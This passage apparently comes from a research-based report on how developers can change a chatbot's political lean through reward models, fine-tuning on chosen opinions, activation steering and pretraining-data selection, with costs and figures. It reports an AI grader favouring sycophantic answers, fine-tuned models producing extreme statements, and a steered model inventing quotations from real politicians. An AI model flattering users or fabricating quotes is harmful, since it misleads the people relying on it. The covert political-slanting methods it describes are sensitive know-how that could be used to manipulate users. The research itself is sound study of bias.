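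Preference training can also shift a chatbot's political opinions even when the rater guidelines don't mention politics. The best-known evidence comes from Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They used a language model to write 13,855 topic-matched pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, and compared the rewards each side received. Three publicly available reward models, all trained on ordinary human preferences, gave higher average rewards to the left-leaning statements. The gap was widest in the largest model, though the three also differed in their training data.

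The researchers then tried to remove human opinion from the ratings. They trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets: school science, facts from Wikipedia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and obvious everyday facts. They used three sizes of starting model with each dataset, and 11 of the 12 resulting reward models favoured the left-leaning statements. Larger models usually leaned further left. The lean was strongest on labour unions, but on taxation the reward models favoured the right.

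Political material in the training data does not explain the result, because the researchers found very little of it and removed what they found. They also checked whether style was responsible. For example, if false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negatives, a reward model trained to penalise the former might also penalise the latter. To test this, they used a very simple model that only counted short word sequences. It reproduced the lean for the everyday facts but not for the other three collections. The cause remains unknown. Some of the left-leaning statements may have been closer to the scientific consensus, and the starting models may have learned in pretraining to associate factual language with one side.

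These were small models by current standards, but some later findings about chatbots fit the same pattern. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots' answers with German parties' positions and found that agreement with left-leaning parties was strongest in the larger models. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that both base models and finished chatbots made mostly left-leaning policy recommendations, though the skew was generally milder in the base models. The stages after pretraining therefore seem to strengthen an existing lean, although this comparison can't separate the effect of preference training from that of other fine-tuning.

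*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the lean follows from the common practice of training chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless, because the assumptions behind these goals correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. For example, a rater who penalises answers that might hurt a minority group may also penalise some conservative positions on immigration or gender. The interaction that Gaebler and colleagues found between helpfulness and liberal answers gives the argument some support. However, their main result is evidence against inevitability, because they made models conservative with little change in harmfulness. The usual training goals may make a chatbot lean left by default, but an owner can offset this.

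Whether reward models appear to favour the left also depends on how researchers measure them. Elle used seven reward models to score the possible answers to 493 US opinion-survey questions and compared the results with the views of 60 demographic groups. On average, the scores best matched the views of people from the American South and people with less formal education, and were a poorer match for people at the ideological extremes. The seven included two of the three public reward models that had leaned left in Fulay and colleagues' test. A reward model can prefer the left-leaning statement in a matched pair and still produce a spread of survey answers unlike that of liberal Americans.

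A reward model's preferences come partly from the language model it was built on. Christian and colleagues prompted ten leading reward models to name the greatest thing ever in one word, then recorded how each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher, while those built on Google's Gemma ranked words about love and relationships higher. The difference appeared even between models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data.

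The researchers trained their own reward models on both foundations to see whether more ratings would remove the gap. With 77,000 rated pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to close most of it, and a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many. The values studied are broad and don't correspond neatly to parties, so the study does not measure political lean. But it indicates that a small set of ratings may only partly override what a reward model inherits, in which case the same political guideline would work differently on different foundations.

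### Training for consistency

An owner can also use preference training to reduce slant. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) focused on bias that appears only when a reader compares two answers. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 wrote a 497-word critique of Christianity but declined to make "a blanket attack on Islam" and offered to criticise particular doctrines and movements instead.

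They trained Qwen3-14B with about 1,000 prompts and an AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, using two kinds of reward. On half the prompts, the judge scored only how directly and substantively the model helped. On the other half, it compared each answer with two prepared examples, one slanted left and one slanted right, and placed it on a scale from 1 to 5. The midpoint, 3, earned the most. The researchers multiplied this score by a second one for helpfulness:

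reward = balance × helpfulness

Multiplying the two scores gives a useless answer a total of zero, even if it is perfectly balanced. If the scores were added, a vague answer that avoided the question could earn a good total for balance alone.

Reinforcement learning raised the probability of answers that scored better than the model's other attempts at the same prompt. The researchers then used a different judge, GPT-5.5, to evaluate the trained model on matched left and right topics. "Sentiment consistency" measures whether the model uses similar rhetoric for both sides. "Helpfulness consistency", despite its name, is the average helpfulness of individual answers.

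| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

Qwen, a small model, beat much larger ones, but the measures closely matched its training. Anthropic's public even-handedness test is a fairer comparison because its prompts are quite different. Qwen's score on that test rose from 82% to 98%, while the best commercial model scored 91%. Grok 4.3 scored 53%, far below Grok 4's earlier 96%, so results on this test can vary greatly between versions of a model. The training also moved Qwen's choices between policy proposals closer to the centre, although the researchers had not aimed for that.

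Phan and colleagues also tested Claude models with Anthropic's published system-prompt instructions on even-handedness. The instructions made the models' rhetoric more consistent but reduced helpfulness by about as much. Training improved consistency without a comparable loss of helpfulness, perhaps because it penalised evasive answers directly.

The method depends on the two prepared examples for each topic. If the left-slanted example is mild and the right-slanted one is extreme, the midpoint will be to the right of centre, and the model will learn to treat that position as balanced. Phan and colleagues checked their examples for this problem, but they wrote them with AI and have not tested human-written ones. An owner could also create a slant on purpose, by choosing uneven examples or by giving the highest reward to a score of 2 or 4. The 50 pairs of topics in the evaluation came from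 US and Western politics. The training covered only single exchanges, so slant that builds up over a long conversation could remain.

### AI graders and the time to a new model

A new guideline takes effect slowly when people do the rating, because the company has to instruct its raters, collect thousands of new comparisons, and check that the raters agree before training begins. AI graders remove most of this delay, because the company can add the guideline to their instructions and have them rate the answers again immediately.

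In Gaebler and colleagues' experiments, Gemma alone produced about 2.35 million scores on individual rubric items, which would take a person around 39,000 hours at one minute each. Once the scores existed, the researchers could change the political setting without new ratings. They only had to choose new winning answers and run a short round of fine-tuning on 2,500 examples. Phan and colleagues likewise needed no human labels for political slant. The remaining delay comes mainly from the training run and the tests before release.

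An owner can avoid collecting new ratings when the grader is a general-purpose model that reads a guideline and follows it. A reward model already trained on old ratings responds much less to written instructions. Elle added text telling reward models to answer as a member of a particular group, and their opinions hardly changed. An owner with that kind of grader would need to collect new ratings and retrain it.

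AI graders can also depart from their guidelines without anyone noticing. Claude's constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Gaebler and colleagues gave Gemma the full text and had it rank answers, but its rankings favoured sycophantic ones. The researchers discovered this only because their rubric gave sycophancy its own visible weight, which came out positive. An ordinary reward model produces a single score, so there would have been no separate number that revealed the fault. After the researchers added a penalty for sycophancy, the trained models' judgements depended much less on the user's stated opinion.

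## Fine-tuning on chosen opinions

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers rather than ratings. A few hundred examples can change a model's political lean, sometimes at a cost of a few hundred dollars or less. The change tends to spread to other topics, so a model trained on opinions about tax may also answer differently about crime or the environment.

### From examples to new weights

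The owner first needs questions paired with answers that express the chosen views. People can write these, but researchers now often have a strong model generate them. For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) started with 200 technical questions about economics, such as what determines the best tax base. They had Claude answer each question as an economist who trusts markets, as one more concerned with market failures and inequality, and as a balanced textbook. Their instructions banned political parties, politicians and partisan buzzwords. They then kept only the questions and answers, without the instructions. The pro-market training set therefore contains arguments against taxing capital, but no statement that these are conservative.

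During training, the model processes each question and predicts the prepared answer token by token. The training software measures the errors with this loss:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens in the prepared answer, and each p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Suppose the prepared answer to "Should immigration be reduced?" begins with "Yes". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.05, that token adds about 3.0 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the token adds about 0.22.

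The software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, and moves on to more examples. It usually goes through the whole set several times. Because the same weights also produce the model's answers about guns, schools and everything else, training on one topic can change its answers on others.

Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For each grid of weights W that the owner wants to modify, the model then uses

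W + (α / r) × B × A

where A and B are two narrow grids that training adjusts, r is their width, and α sets the strength of the addition. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With r at 16, A and B together contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. An owner can store the adapter separately and remove it to restore the old model, or merge it into the weights.

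### RightWingGPT and PoliTune

The best-known early demonstration was RightWingGPT. In January 2023, the researcher David Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political tests, and its answers leaned left on 14 of them. *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023) describes how he then trained a related OpenAI model, GPT Davinci, to lean right. He started with 354 right-leaning answers to test questions and at least 224 longer answers, partly inspired by conservative writers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. Another OpenAI model rephrased this material to enlarge the training set to 5,282 examples. The computing cost less than $300, including trials and testing.

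RightWingGPT consistently gave right-of-centre answers on political tests it had not been trained on. This is good evidence that the model learned more than a list of answers, but the new tests covered similar subjects in a similar format. They did not show how much the training would affect an ordinary conversation, although the people Rozado invited to try the model agreed that it leaned right.

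In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado went on to create LeftWingGPT, a new RightWingGPT and DepolarizingGPT, which was meant to favor neither side. *How Chatbots became Political* reports that training the left- and right-wing models cost about $2,000 in total, and that the sources included *The New Yorker* for the left-wing model and *National Review* for the right-wing one.

In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) extended the approach to models that anyone can download. They took right-leaning posts from Truth Social, a platform popular with conservatives, and left-leaning ones from political forums on Reddit. They used Llama 3 70B to discard posts that did not express the intended ideology and to write an instruction that each remaining post could answer. They then used the resulting 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples to train adapters for Llama 3 8B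 and Mistral 7B.

The researchers had GPT-4 score the trained models' answers from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). Llama's scores approached 20 during training on the right-leaning set, and its Political Compass position moved right. Training on the left-leaning set moved it left. The scores came from only four prompts, including requests for the model's ideology and its opinion of Donald Trump, so they are weak evidence of how the models would answer less direct questions.

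Training on real posts also made Llama's answers short, repetitive and lower-case. Agiza and colleagues therefore had the larger model write new answers for each side. They then trained on 2,800 right-leaning or 2,300 left-leaning pairs with direct preference optimisation, which made the answers more coherent. Training on posts without matching instructions was less effective at producing the intended lean.

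Sherief Reda, one of the researchers, described the effort as "about a day on a laptop computer" in Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned*, but the published experiments used a single A40, a data-centre graphics processor. Both require a tiny amount of computing compared with training the original model.

### One topic can move another

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, tested whether training a model on one political topic affects its opinions on others. Starting from survey questions on six topics, they had GPT-4 write about 1,000 questions per topic, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. They removed questions that also touched on another of the six topics, then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on one topic at a time.

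Both models usually moved in the intended direction on the other topics too. For example, GPT-3.5 leaned strongly right on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), some of its shifts approached the maximum of 2. The effect still appeared with only 100 examples, or when political examples made up 2% of the training data. GPT-4 wrote and graded the material, which could have inflated the result, but the researchers found its grades agreed well with those of human annotators and two other models.

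The training data in that study was openly political. Graham and colleagues tested whether much more ordinary-looking material could have the same effect. They trained GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 examples, all of which passed OpenAI's automated moderation. They then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's on subjects absent from the training data.

An AI judge scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), so a negative shift from the baseline is a move to the right. The researchers use *breadth* to mean the range of subjects on which the average shift clearly differs from zero. Each of the two slanted economics sets shifted answers in all ten main subject areas, including criminal justice, health, education and personal relationships. They also affected many answers about food, leisure and other everyday preferences. Answers to questions chosen to have no political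 side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed.

### The same examples in a prompt

*Amplification* measures what training adds beyond showing the model the same kind of examples in its system prompt:

amplification = shift from training − shift from prompting.

The researchers made the prompted version by giving the original GPT-4.1 five random examples from the training set and telling it to continue with the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five different selections of examples. On new economics questions, prompting had an effect close to that of training. It moved answers by −0.21 with the right-leaning examples and +0.17 with the left-leaning ones, compared with −0.26 and +0.24 for training.

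On other subjects, the two directions behaved quite differently:

| Subject | Right-leaning, trained | Right-leaning, prompted | Left-leaning, trained | Left-leaning, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.31 | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Environment | −0.22 | −0.11 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| Health | −0.18 | +0.02 | +0.24 | +0.19 |
| Education | −0.25 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.17 |
| Cultural taste | −0.11 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.15 |
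| Average of all ten | −0.20 | −0.01 | +0.20 | +0.15 |

Prompting produced about three-quarters of the leftward shift but almost none of the rightward one. GPT-4.1 already leaned left, so a few left-leaning examples may have been enough to bring out more left-leaning answers, while a conservative position on crime required a change in the weights. Prompting therefore gives an owner an easy way to preview the effects of training, but it may miss large ones.

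### How ordinary can the data be?

Graham and colleagues also tried material that a business might plausibly use, and their results show that a company could change its chatbot's politics by accident. Fine-tuning on 62 finance questions with market-oriented or interventionist answers produced 73% to 78% of the shift from the main economics sets. A set of 50 answers on workplace policy, written in the style of a diversity-focused human-resources consultant, shifted the model left about 90% as much as the left-leaning economics set did.

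Training on musical preferences also shifted the model's political answers. The researchers trained one model on 100 answers that favoured country music and another on 100 that favoured pop, indie and hip-hop, then tested both on a German voting-advice questionnaire. The original GPT-4.1 agreed most with the Greens and 24% with the AfD, the most right-wing party in parliament. Training on the country-music answers raised agreement with the AfD to 89%.

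The music answers mentioned no policies or parties, but they expressed cultural attitudes. One recommended traditional songs for children because the lyrics "aren't filthy". Six AI judges assessed the music answers and the options in a separate forced-choice test, and identified the intended political side in 92% of their judgements. The model probably recognised the kind of person who would give such answers and then answered other questions as that person might. Graham and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it directly.

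The economics result is strong evidence of a real political shift in GPT-4.1. Three other AI judges found nearly the same pattern. In a test without a judge, the models chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on other subjects. The original model chose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time, compared with 42% after right-leaning training and 86% after left-leaning training. Training on text published by think tanks also produced shifts in the expected directions, but they were smaller, and that text was openly political.

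The evidence is weaker on how much of the rightward movement came from the slant of the training answers. In a repeat of the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, the right-leaning economics set moved the average score by −0.04, but the balanced set moved it by −0.06. On the Political Compass, the balanced set also moved GPT-4.1 slightly farther right economically than the right-leaning academic set did. Any sober economics text may pull a left-leaning model towards the centre. On GPT-4.1's free answers, however, the right-leaning set had about four times the effect of the balanced one, so the slant mattered there.

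Some trained models also produced extreme statements, including claims about race and intelligence and defences of political violence. The model trained on right-leaning economics scored 0.28 for extremity on prompts designed to elicit far-right views, up from 0.09. Its score on far-left prompts also rose, from 0.11 to 0.31. This suggests that training both changed the model's politics and weakened its resistance to extreme requests in general.

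*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, called "coastal" and "southern", trained to support different teams. The author expected one to become liberal and the other conservative. Both versions' political answers changed, but they were similar on most of the nine questions and had no clear overall lean. A cultural association that seems obvious to people may be too weak in a model to determine its politics.

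### Trump's style and neutral conversations

Another experiment tested whether training on a writing style alone could change a chatbot's political answers. A researcher took 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by Alfred Russel Wallace and had GPT-4o mini rewrite them in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. An AI model rated almost all the rewritten excerpts politically neutral, and rated more of the few exceptions left-wing than right-wing. The researcher then trained GPT-4.1 on the rewritten text.

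The trained model gave significantly more authoritarian answers on the Political Compass. A version trained on an equal mix of rewritten and original excerpts moved in the same direction, but not as far. Trump's style is well known, so GPT-4.1 may have associated it with him and adopted some of his views, just as it seems to have inferred a type of person from the music answers.

This evidence is only suggestive. The researcher gave each model the test ten times, which accounts for chance variation in its answers but not for differences between training runs. The Political Compass is also a poor measure of this kind of change. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning often shifted models' scores significantly whatever the training data was about. The version trained only on Wallace's original text is a useful comparison, but a result based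 on free-form answers would be more convincing.

Subliminal learning could also explain the result of the Trump experiment, because GPT-4o mini wrote the training data and both models came from OpenAI. Earlier research had found that one model can pass traits to a related model in this way, through apparently meaningless data, so Graham and colleagues used Claude to write training data for GPT-4.1. Repeating the Trump experiment with a writer from another company would help to rule out this explanation.

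Researchers at Stanford tested whether a model could absorb people's opinions from their reactions to neutral conversations. They used ratings that people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico gave to chatbot answers, and left out every conversation about values or controversial topics. With roughly 600 pairs of preferred and rejected answers from each country, they trained four versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, using preference training rather than supervised fine-tuning.

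The versions did not move reliably closer to the opinions of the country whose raters had trained them. The researchers scored how similar each version's answers were to public opinion in international surveys. The US and UK versions scored slightly higher for their own countries than for the others, by about 0.02, while the Chilean and Mexican versions scored slightly lower for theirs. Chance could explain all four differences. The writing styles were also hard to tell apart. A classifier correctly identified whether a text came from the US or the UK version only 53% of the time.

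This result makes it less likely that ordinary raters unknowingly transfer their politics through small talk, but it is not conclusive. The model was about one twenty-fourth the size of Gemma 3 12B, the number of pairs was small, and the researchers grouped raters by country rather than by party. Commercial developers train much larger models on far more ratings.

### Moving one issue only

Spillover is a problem for an owner who wants to change only a chatbot's answers on immigration. The owner would need to test many other topics before release, and could still miss an effect on one that nobody thought to test.

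Mixing ordinary material into the training data somewhat reduces the spillover to other subjects. Graham and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on equal numbers of economics examples and generic ones, such as programming questions. With the left-leaning economics set, about half of the spillover remained, and it was still detectable in all ten areas. With the right-leaning set, almost all of it disappeared, and clear shifts remained only on the environment and science. Mixing may therefore work much better against right-leaning spillover than left-leaning. Rewriting the economics answers in a typical chatbot tone also reduced the spillover, from an average shift of −0.20 to −0.13 for the right-leaning set.

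A more targeted method protects the parts of the model that influence many political topics at once. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained left- and right-leaning versions of four small models on each of six topics. They then looked for neurons, the units in a model's layers, that behaved differently in the two versions. About 4.35% of the neurons differed on every topic, and about 0.65% differed on only one.

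To test whether these neurons affected the answers, the researchers copied the neurons' activity from a right-leaning version into the original model as it wrote. Copying the general neurons moved answers to the right across topics, while copying the topic-specific ones mainly affected a single topic. The researchers then froze the general neurons' weights during fine-tuning. This preserved the intended change but reduced spillover by only 20% on average.

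If the owner wants to change only one answer or a narrow group of answers, a topic rule in the system prompt is usually safer. Fine-tuning has an advantage when the new stance has to hold across many phrasings, or when developers will use the model without the owner's prompt. But later training may weaken the new stance.

Fine-tuning need not reduce general ability. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 94.6% before training, and all but one of Graham and colleagues' trained versions scored within a percentage point of that. The exception, trained on false, pseudoscientific answers about food safety, fell to 78.4%. School mathematics is only one measure of ability, and a model can keep its mathematical skills while becoming less safe, as the higher extremity scores show. An owner who ran only the usual ability tests would miss both the political spillover and the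 loss of safety.

The training itself can be very quick. Graham and colleagues trained 16 Gemma adapters in about 1.3 hours on one H100 graphics processor, or roughly five minutes each. A company with a much larger model would need more computing power, but it would probably still spend most of its time preparing the examples and testing the result.

### Steering the model's internal state

Activation steering changes a model's answers while it is writing them, without new training or extra instructions. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation or internal state. Researchers look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait such as partisanship, then add it to the state:

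new state = state + α × d

Here d is the direction and α is the strength, which is positive for one side and negative for the other. The model's remaining layers then work from the altered state. According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), a common way to find d is to average the states for texts that express the trait, average those for texts that don't, and subtract one average from the other.

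*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, June 2026) applied the technique to US party politics, using Llama 3.1 8B and 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At each of the model's 32 layers, Tam trained a simple classifier to predict the author's party from the model's internal state. Given a random tweet from each party, the layer 18 classifier could tell which was the Republican's about 94% of the time, compared with about 72% for the simpler method of subtracting averages. Tam chose layer 18 because the partisan signal was already stable there and enough layers remained to turn a change in the internal state into fluent text.

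Tam then steered the model on 150 unfinished sentences and questions, changing its internal state by 15% to 30% of that state's overall size. The model continued "Medicare for All would" with a promise of comprehensive coverage for every American when steered left, and predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. Steering also changed its answers to some questions without obvious political content. Asked where to move in the United States, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa, among others, when steered right. Its advice on cars and home energy hardly changed.

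The method was much less precise than these examples suggest. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam steered it. It also invented quotations from real people, including one in which a Republican congressman estimated the tax increase that Medicare for All would require. An owner who used this method could end up publishing false statements about politicians along with the intended slant.

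Tam also tried to make the model more neutral by removing the partisan direction:

new state = state − (state · d) × d

When d is scaled to a length of 1, the term in brackets is the state's component in the partisan direction, so subtracting it removes that component. After the subtraction, a sentence about Bernie Sanders became a plain biographical description, but "Medicare for All would" still led to a conservative argument, and the sentence about Obamacare still made a left-leaning argument. Partisanship probably either occupies more than one direction or reappears in later layers.

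The study covers one small model and gives examples rather than a count of how many stances changed, so it is better evidence that the method can work than that it works reliably. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) supports the basic finding with a different method. The researchers shifted models' political answers in several languages by altering the output of selected attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text.

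Steering could be as quick for an owner to adjust as a prompt and as hard for users to detect as a change in the weights. Once the owner has found a direction, they can adjust its strength by changing a single number, and there is no instruction for a user to extract. Steering requires access to the model's internal state, which the owner has but a developer using the API normally does not. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) warns that it can also make the text less fluent or the reasoning worse. The right layer and direction differ between models.

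These are research experiments, and none reports that a company has used activation steering to change a public chatbot's politics. Tam's experiment was possible because Llama's weights are public. Outsiders could not look for steering inside a closed model in the same way.

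## Selecting the pretraining data

Fine-tuning and steering adjust a model that has already been trained on large amounts of text. An owner who trains a new model can choose the text it learns from. This is the slowest and most expensive way to change a chatbot's politics, and its effects are the hardest to study because most researchers cannot afford to train full models from scratch on politically different data. Researchers have instead measured the political content of existing training sets and trained finished models further on partisan text.

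### From web crawl to training mix

Most pretraining text comes from large crawls of the web. Developers filter out spam and duplicates, then decide how much to take from each source. An owner can drop some sources, change the proportions of others, or train the model on favoured documents several times. The owner can also have another model rewrite documents before training, or add documents, including AI-written ones, near the end of the training run.

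The Latvian developer Tilde openly removed text for political reasons. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe in *TildeOpen LLM* how they built a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. They first removed blacklisted websites, including Russian state-controlled outlets banned in the EU. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so they sorted it into 200 clusters by vocabulary and dropped the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This second step removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

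The researchers argue that Russian law punishes dissent on the war and on LGBT rights, so Russian web text on these subjects mostly reflects the state's view. But filtering by topic also removes independent writing about them, and the researchers accept that they may have lost social and cultural nuance. They did not test the model's political answers, so the filter's effect on them is unknown.

For languages with little material, Tilde also repeated text up to 2.5 times to improve grammar and vocabulary. An owner could repeat the archive of a favoured magazine in the same way. Bergmanis and colleagues stayed below three repetitions because earlier research had found that models become more likely to memorise text word for word at three or four.

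### How reweighting changes the mix

Political text makes up a small part of a typical corpus, so an owner can change its balance while leaving almost everything else alone. Ceron and colleagues' figures for OLMo 3's main pretraining collection, 3.84% left-leaning and 2.17% right-leaning, can serve as an example. If a group of documents has a share *s* and the owner includes each one *w* times, its new share is

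new share = w × s / [1 + (w − 1) × s].

When *w* is 2.5, the right-leaning share becomes 0.05425 / 1.03255, or 5.25%. The corpus grows by only 3.3%, but right-leaning documents outnumber left-leaning ones by 1.4 to 1.

| Change to the corpus | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.84% | 2.17% |
| Include right-leaning documents 1.77 times | 3.78% | 3.78% |
| Include right-leaning documents 2.5 times | 3.72% | 5.25% |
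| Drop all left-leaning documents | 0% | 2.26% |

An average of 1.77 means including every right-leaning document once and about three-quarters of them a second time. The percentages count documents rather than words, and the sample excluded code and mathematics, so political text is a smaller share of everything the model processes than these figures. Balancing the corpus this way would not necessarily produce a balanced model.

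To reweight documents by political lean, the owner first has to classify them, which takes a lot of computing time and is prone to error. Ceron and colleagues used two mid-sized language models, which took about 24 hours to process 100,000 documents on one graphics processor. At that rate, a billion documents would take 240,000 processor-hours. Smaller classifiers would be faster, but the ones the researchers tried were much less accurate.

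Even the better classifier could introduce a slant. On 2,923 US news articles labelled by people, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. An owner who used it to remove all partisan news would therefore leave in 41% of the left-leaning articles and 25% of the right-leaning ones. On a smaller set of web documents the gap was narrower, at 89% and 81%.

### What open training sets contain

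Ceron and colleagues applied this classifier to random samples from the training data of three models. They took about 474,000 English documents from OLMo 3's main collection and between 145,000 and 224,000 from each of the other sets.

| Training data | Documents with a political lean | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pretraining | 6.0% | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3, late pretraining | 4.9% | 1.66 |
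| Falcon2, pretraining | 4.5% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 6.2% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3, fine-tuning | 2.6% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3, preference training | 2.3% | 4.46 |

The data for the later stages therefore contained less political material, but that material was more one-sided. Since the classifier missed more left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones, the true skew may be larger.

The researchers then compared the data with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. For each issue, they scored the documents with

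data stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing).

In the Pythia sample, for example, 459 documents supported a restrictive migration policy and 533 opposed one, for a score of −74/992, or about −0.07. The researchers calculated how closely these scores followed the model's stances across the eight issues. The correlation averaged 0.88 over seven pairings of a model with a training set, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was already 0.92 for the OLMo 3 base model and its main pretraining data, and 0.96 after fine-tuning. For Pythia it was 0.66, which could be due to chance.

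These correlations do not show what would happen if an owner changed the data, as Ceron and colleagues point out. Each is based on only eight issues. The four pretraining sets also had nearly the same pattern of stances, with an average correlation of 0.96, even though the researchers had chosen models whose data barely overlapped. A model would therefore match another model's training data almost as well as its own. Both the data and the answers could also reflect a third factor, such as which positions are easiest to defend in the writing style developers prefer.

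The similarity between the sets suggests that ordinary quality filtering has little effect on a corpus's political direction. The filtering did change how strong some stances were, particularly on economic and foreign policy. An owner who wants a different direction would probably have to deliberately select data for it.

### Early experiments with partisan text

A stronger test is to change the data and measure the model again. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, did this with two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used continued pretraining, which trains an already pretrained model to predict text from a new collection. They built six collections of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites, and the same three from Reddit. They removed posts that a classifier labelled hateful.

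RoBERTa fills in missing words and cannot hold a conversation, so the researchers adapted the Political Compass test. They followed each statement with "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities RoBERTa gave to words such as "agree" and "oppose". For GPT-2, they had another model judge whether its written response agreed with each statement.

The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest reported shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 on the conservative side to 3.03 on the liberal side, on a scale from −10 to 10. Most shifts were far smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90, while news changed them by 0.64 and 0.61. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to either extreme.

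Feng and colleagues concluded that the political lean a model acquires in its original pretraining is hard to change. Their results reasonably supported that conclusion, but both models were tiny by current standards, and Political Compass scores depend on how researchers administer the test. The experiment is good evidence that partisan text can move a model in the expected direction, but it is not a reliable guide to how far a modern chatbot would move.

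### State media in training data

Later work has focused on text that governments control. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched for such text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set. They looked for documents that shared many five-word sequences with about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of President Xi Jinping.

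They found matches for 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese collection, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. Because other sites have copied this material, a blacklist of official sites would miss most of it.

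To test the effect of state-controlled news, the researchers trained Llama 2 13B, which had learned from very little Chinese text, on up to 64,000 extra documents. They trained one version on scripted news, a second on other state-controlled news about similar subjects, and a third on random Chinese web text without known state material. They then fine-tuned every version on the same English instructions and asked each one 144 questions about Chinese politics. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a version without the extra documents.

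After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the training had no effect. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, though by less, so part of the effect came from training on Chinese text. The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. The extra documents came at the end of pretraining, and Waight and colleagues note that models tend to be influenced more by what they learn last. The same articles might have less effect if they were scattered through a full training run, which gives an owner who wants influence a reason to add favoured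 material late.

Commercial models show a pattern consistent with this experiment. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. On questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the country 75% of the time, compared with 53% on other questions. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mostly within their own borders, answers in the local language tended to favour the government more where the press was less free.

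This is weaker evidence about training data, because a company may also fine-tune or moderate its model differently in each language. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* makes a similar point about models from different regions. A developer's location affects its training data, choice of languages and moderation rules, and outsiders struggle to separate these effects.

A corpus's political balance can also change because publishers withdraw from it. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted pages from state-owned and state-influenced outlets in FineWeb, a widely used set of web crawls. They separated outlets with editorial independence, such as the BBC, from those under government control, such as Russia's RT. In the English data, government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of these pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

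The increase looks less dramatic as a share of the whole corpus. State media of both kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages. Multiplying the figures gives these approximate shares:

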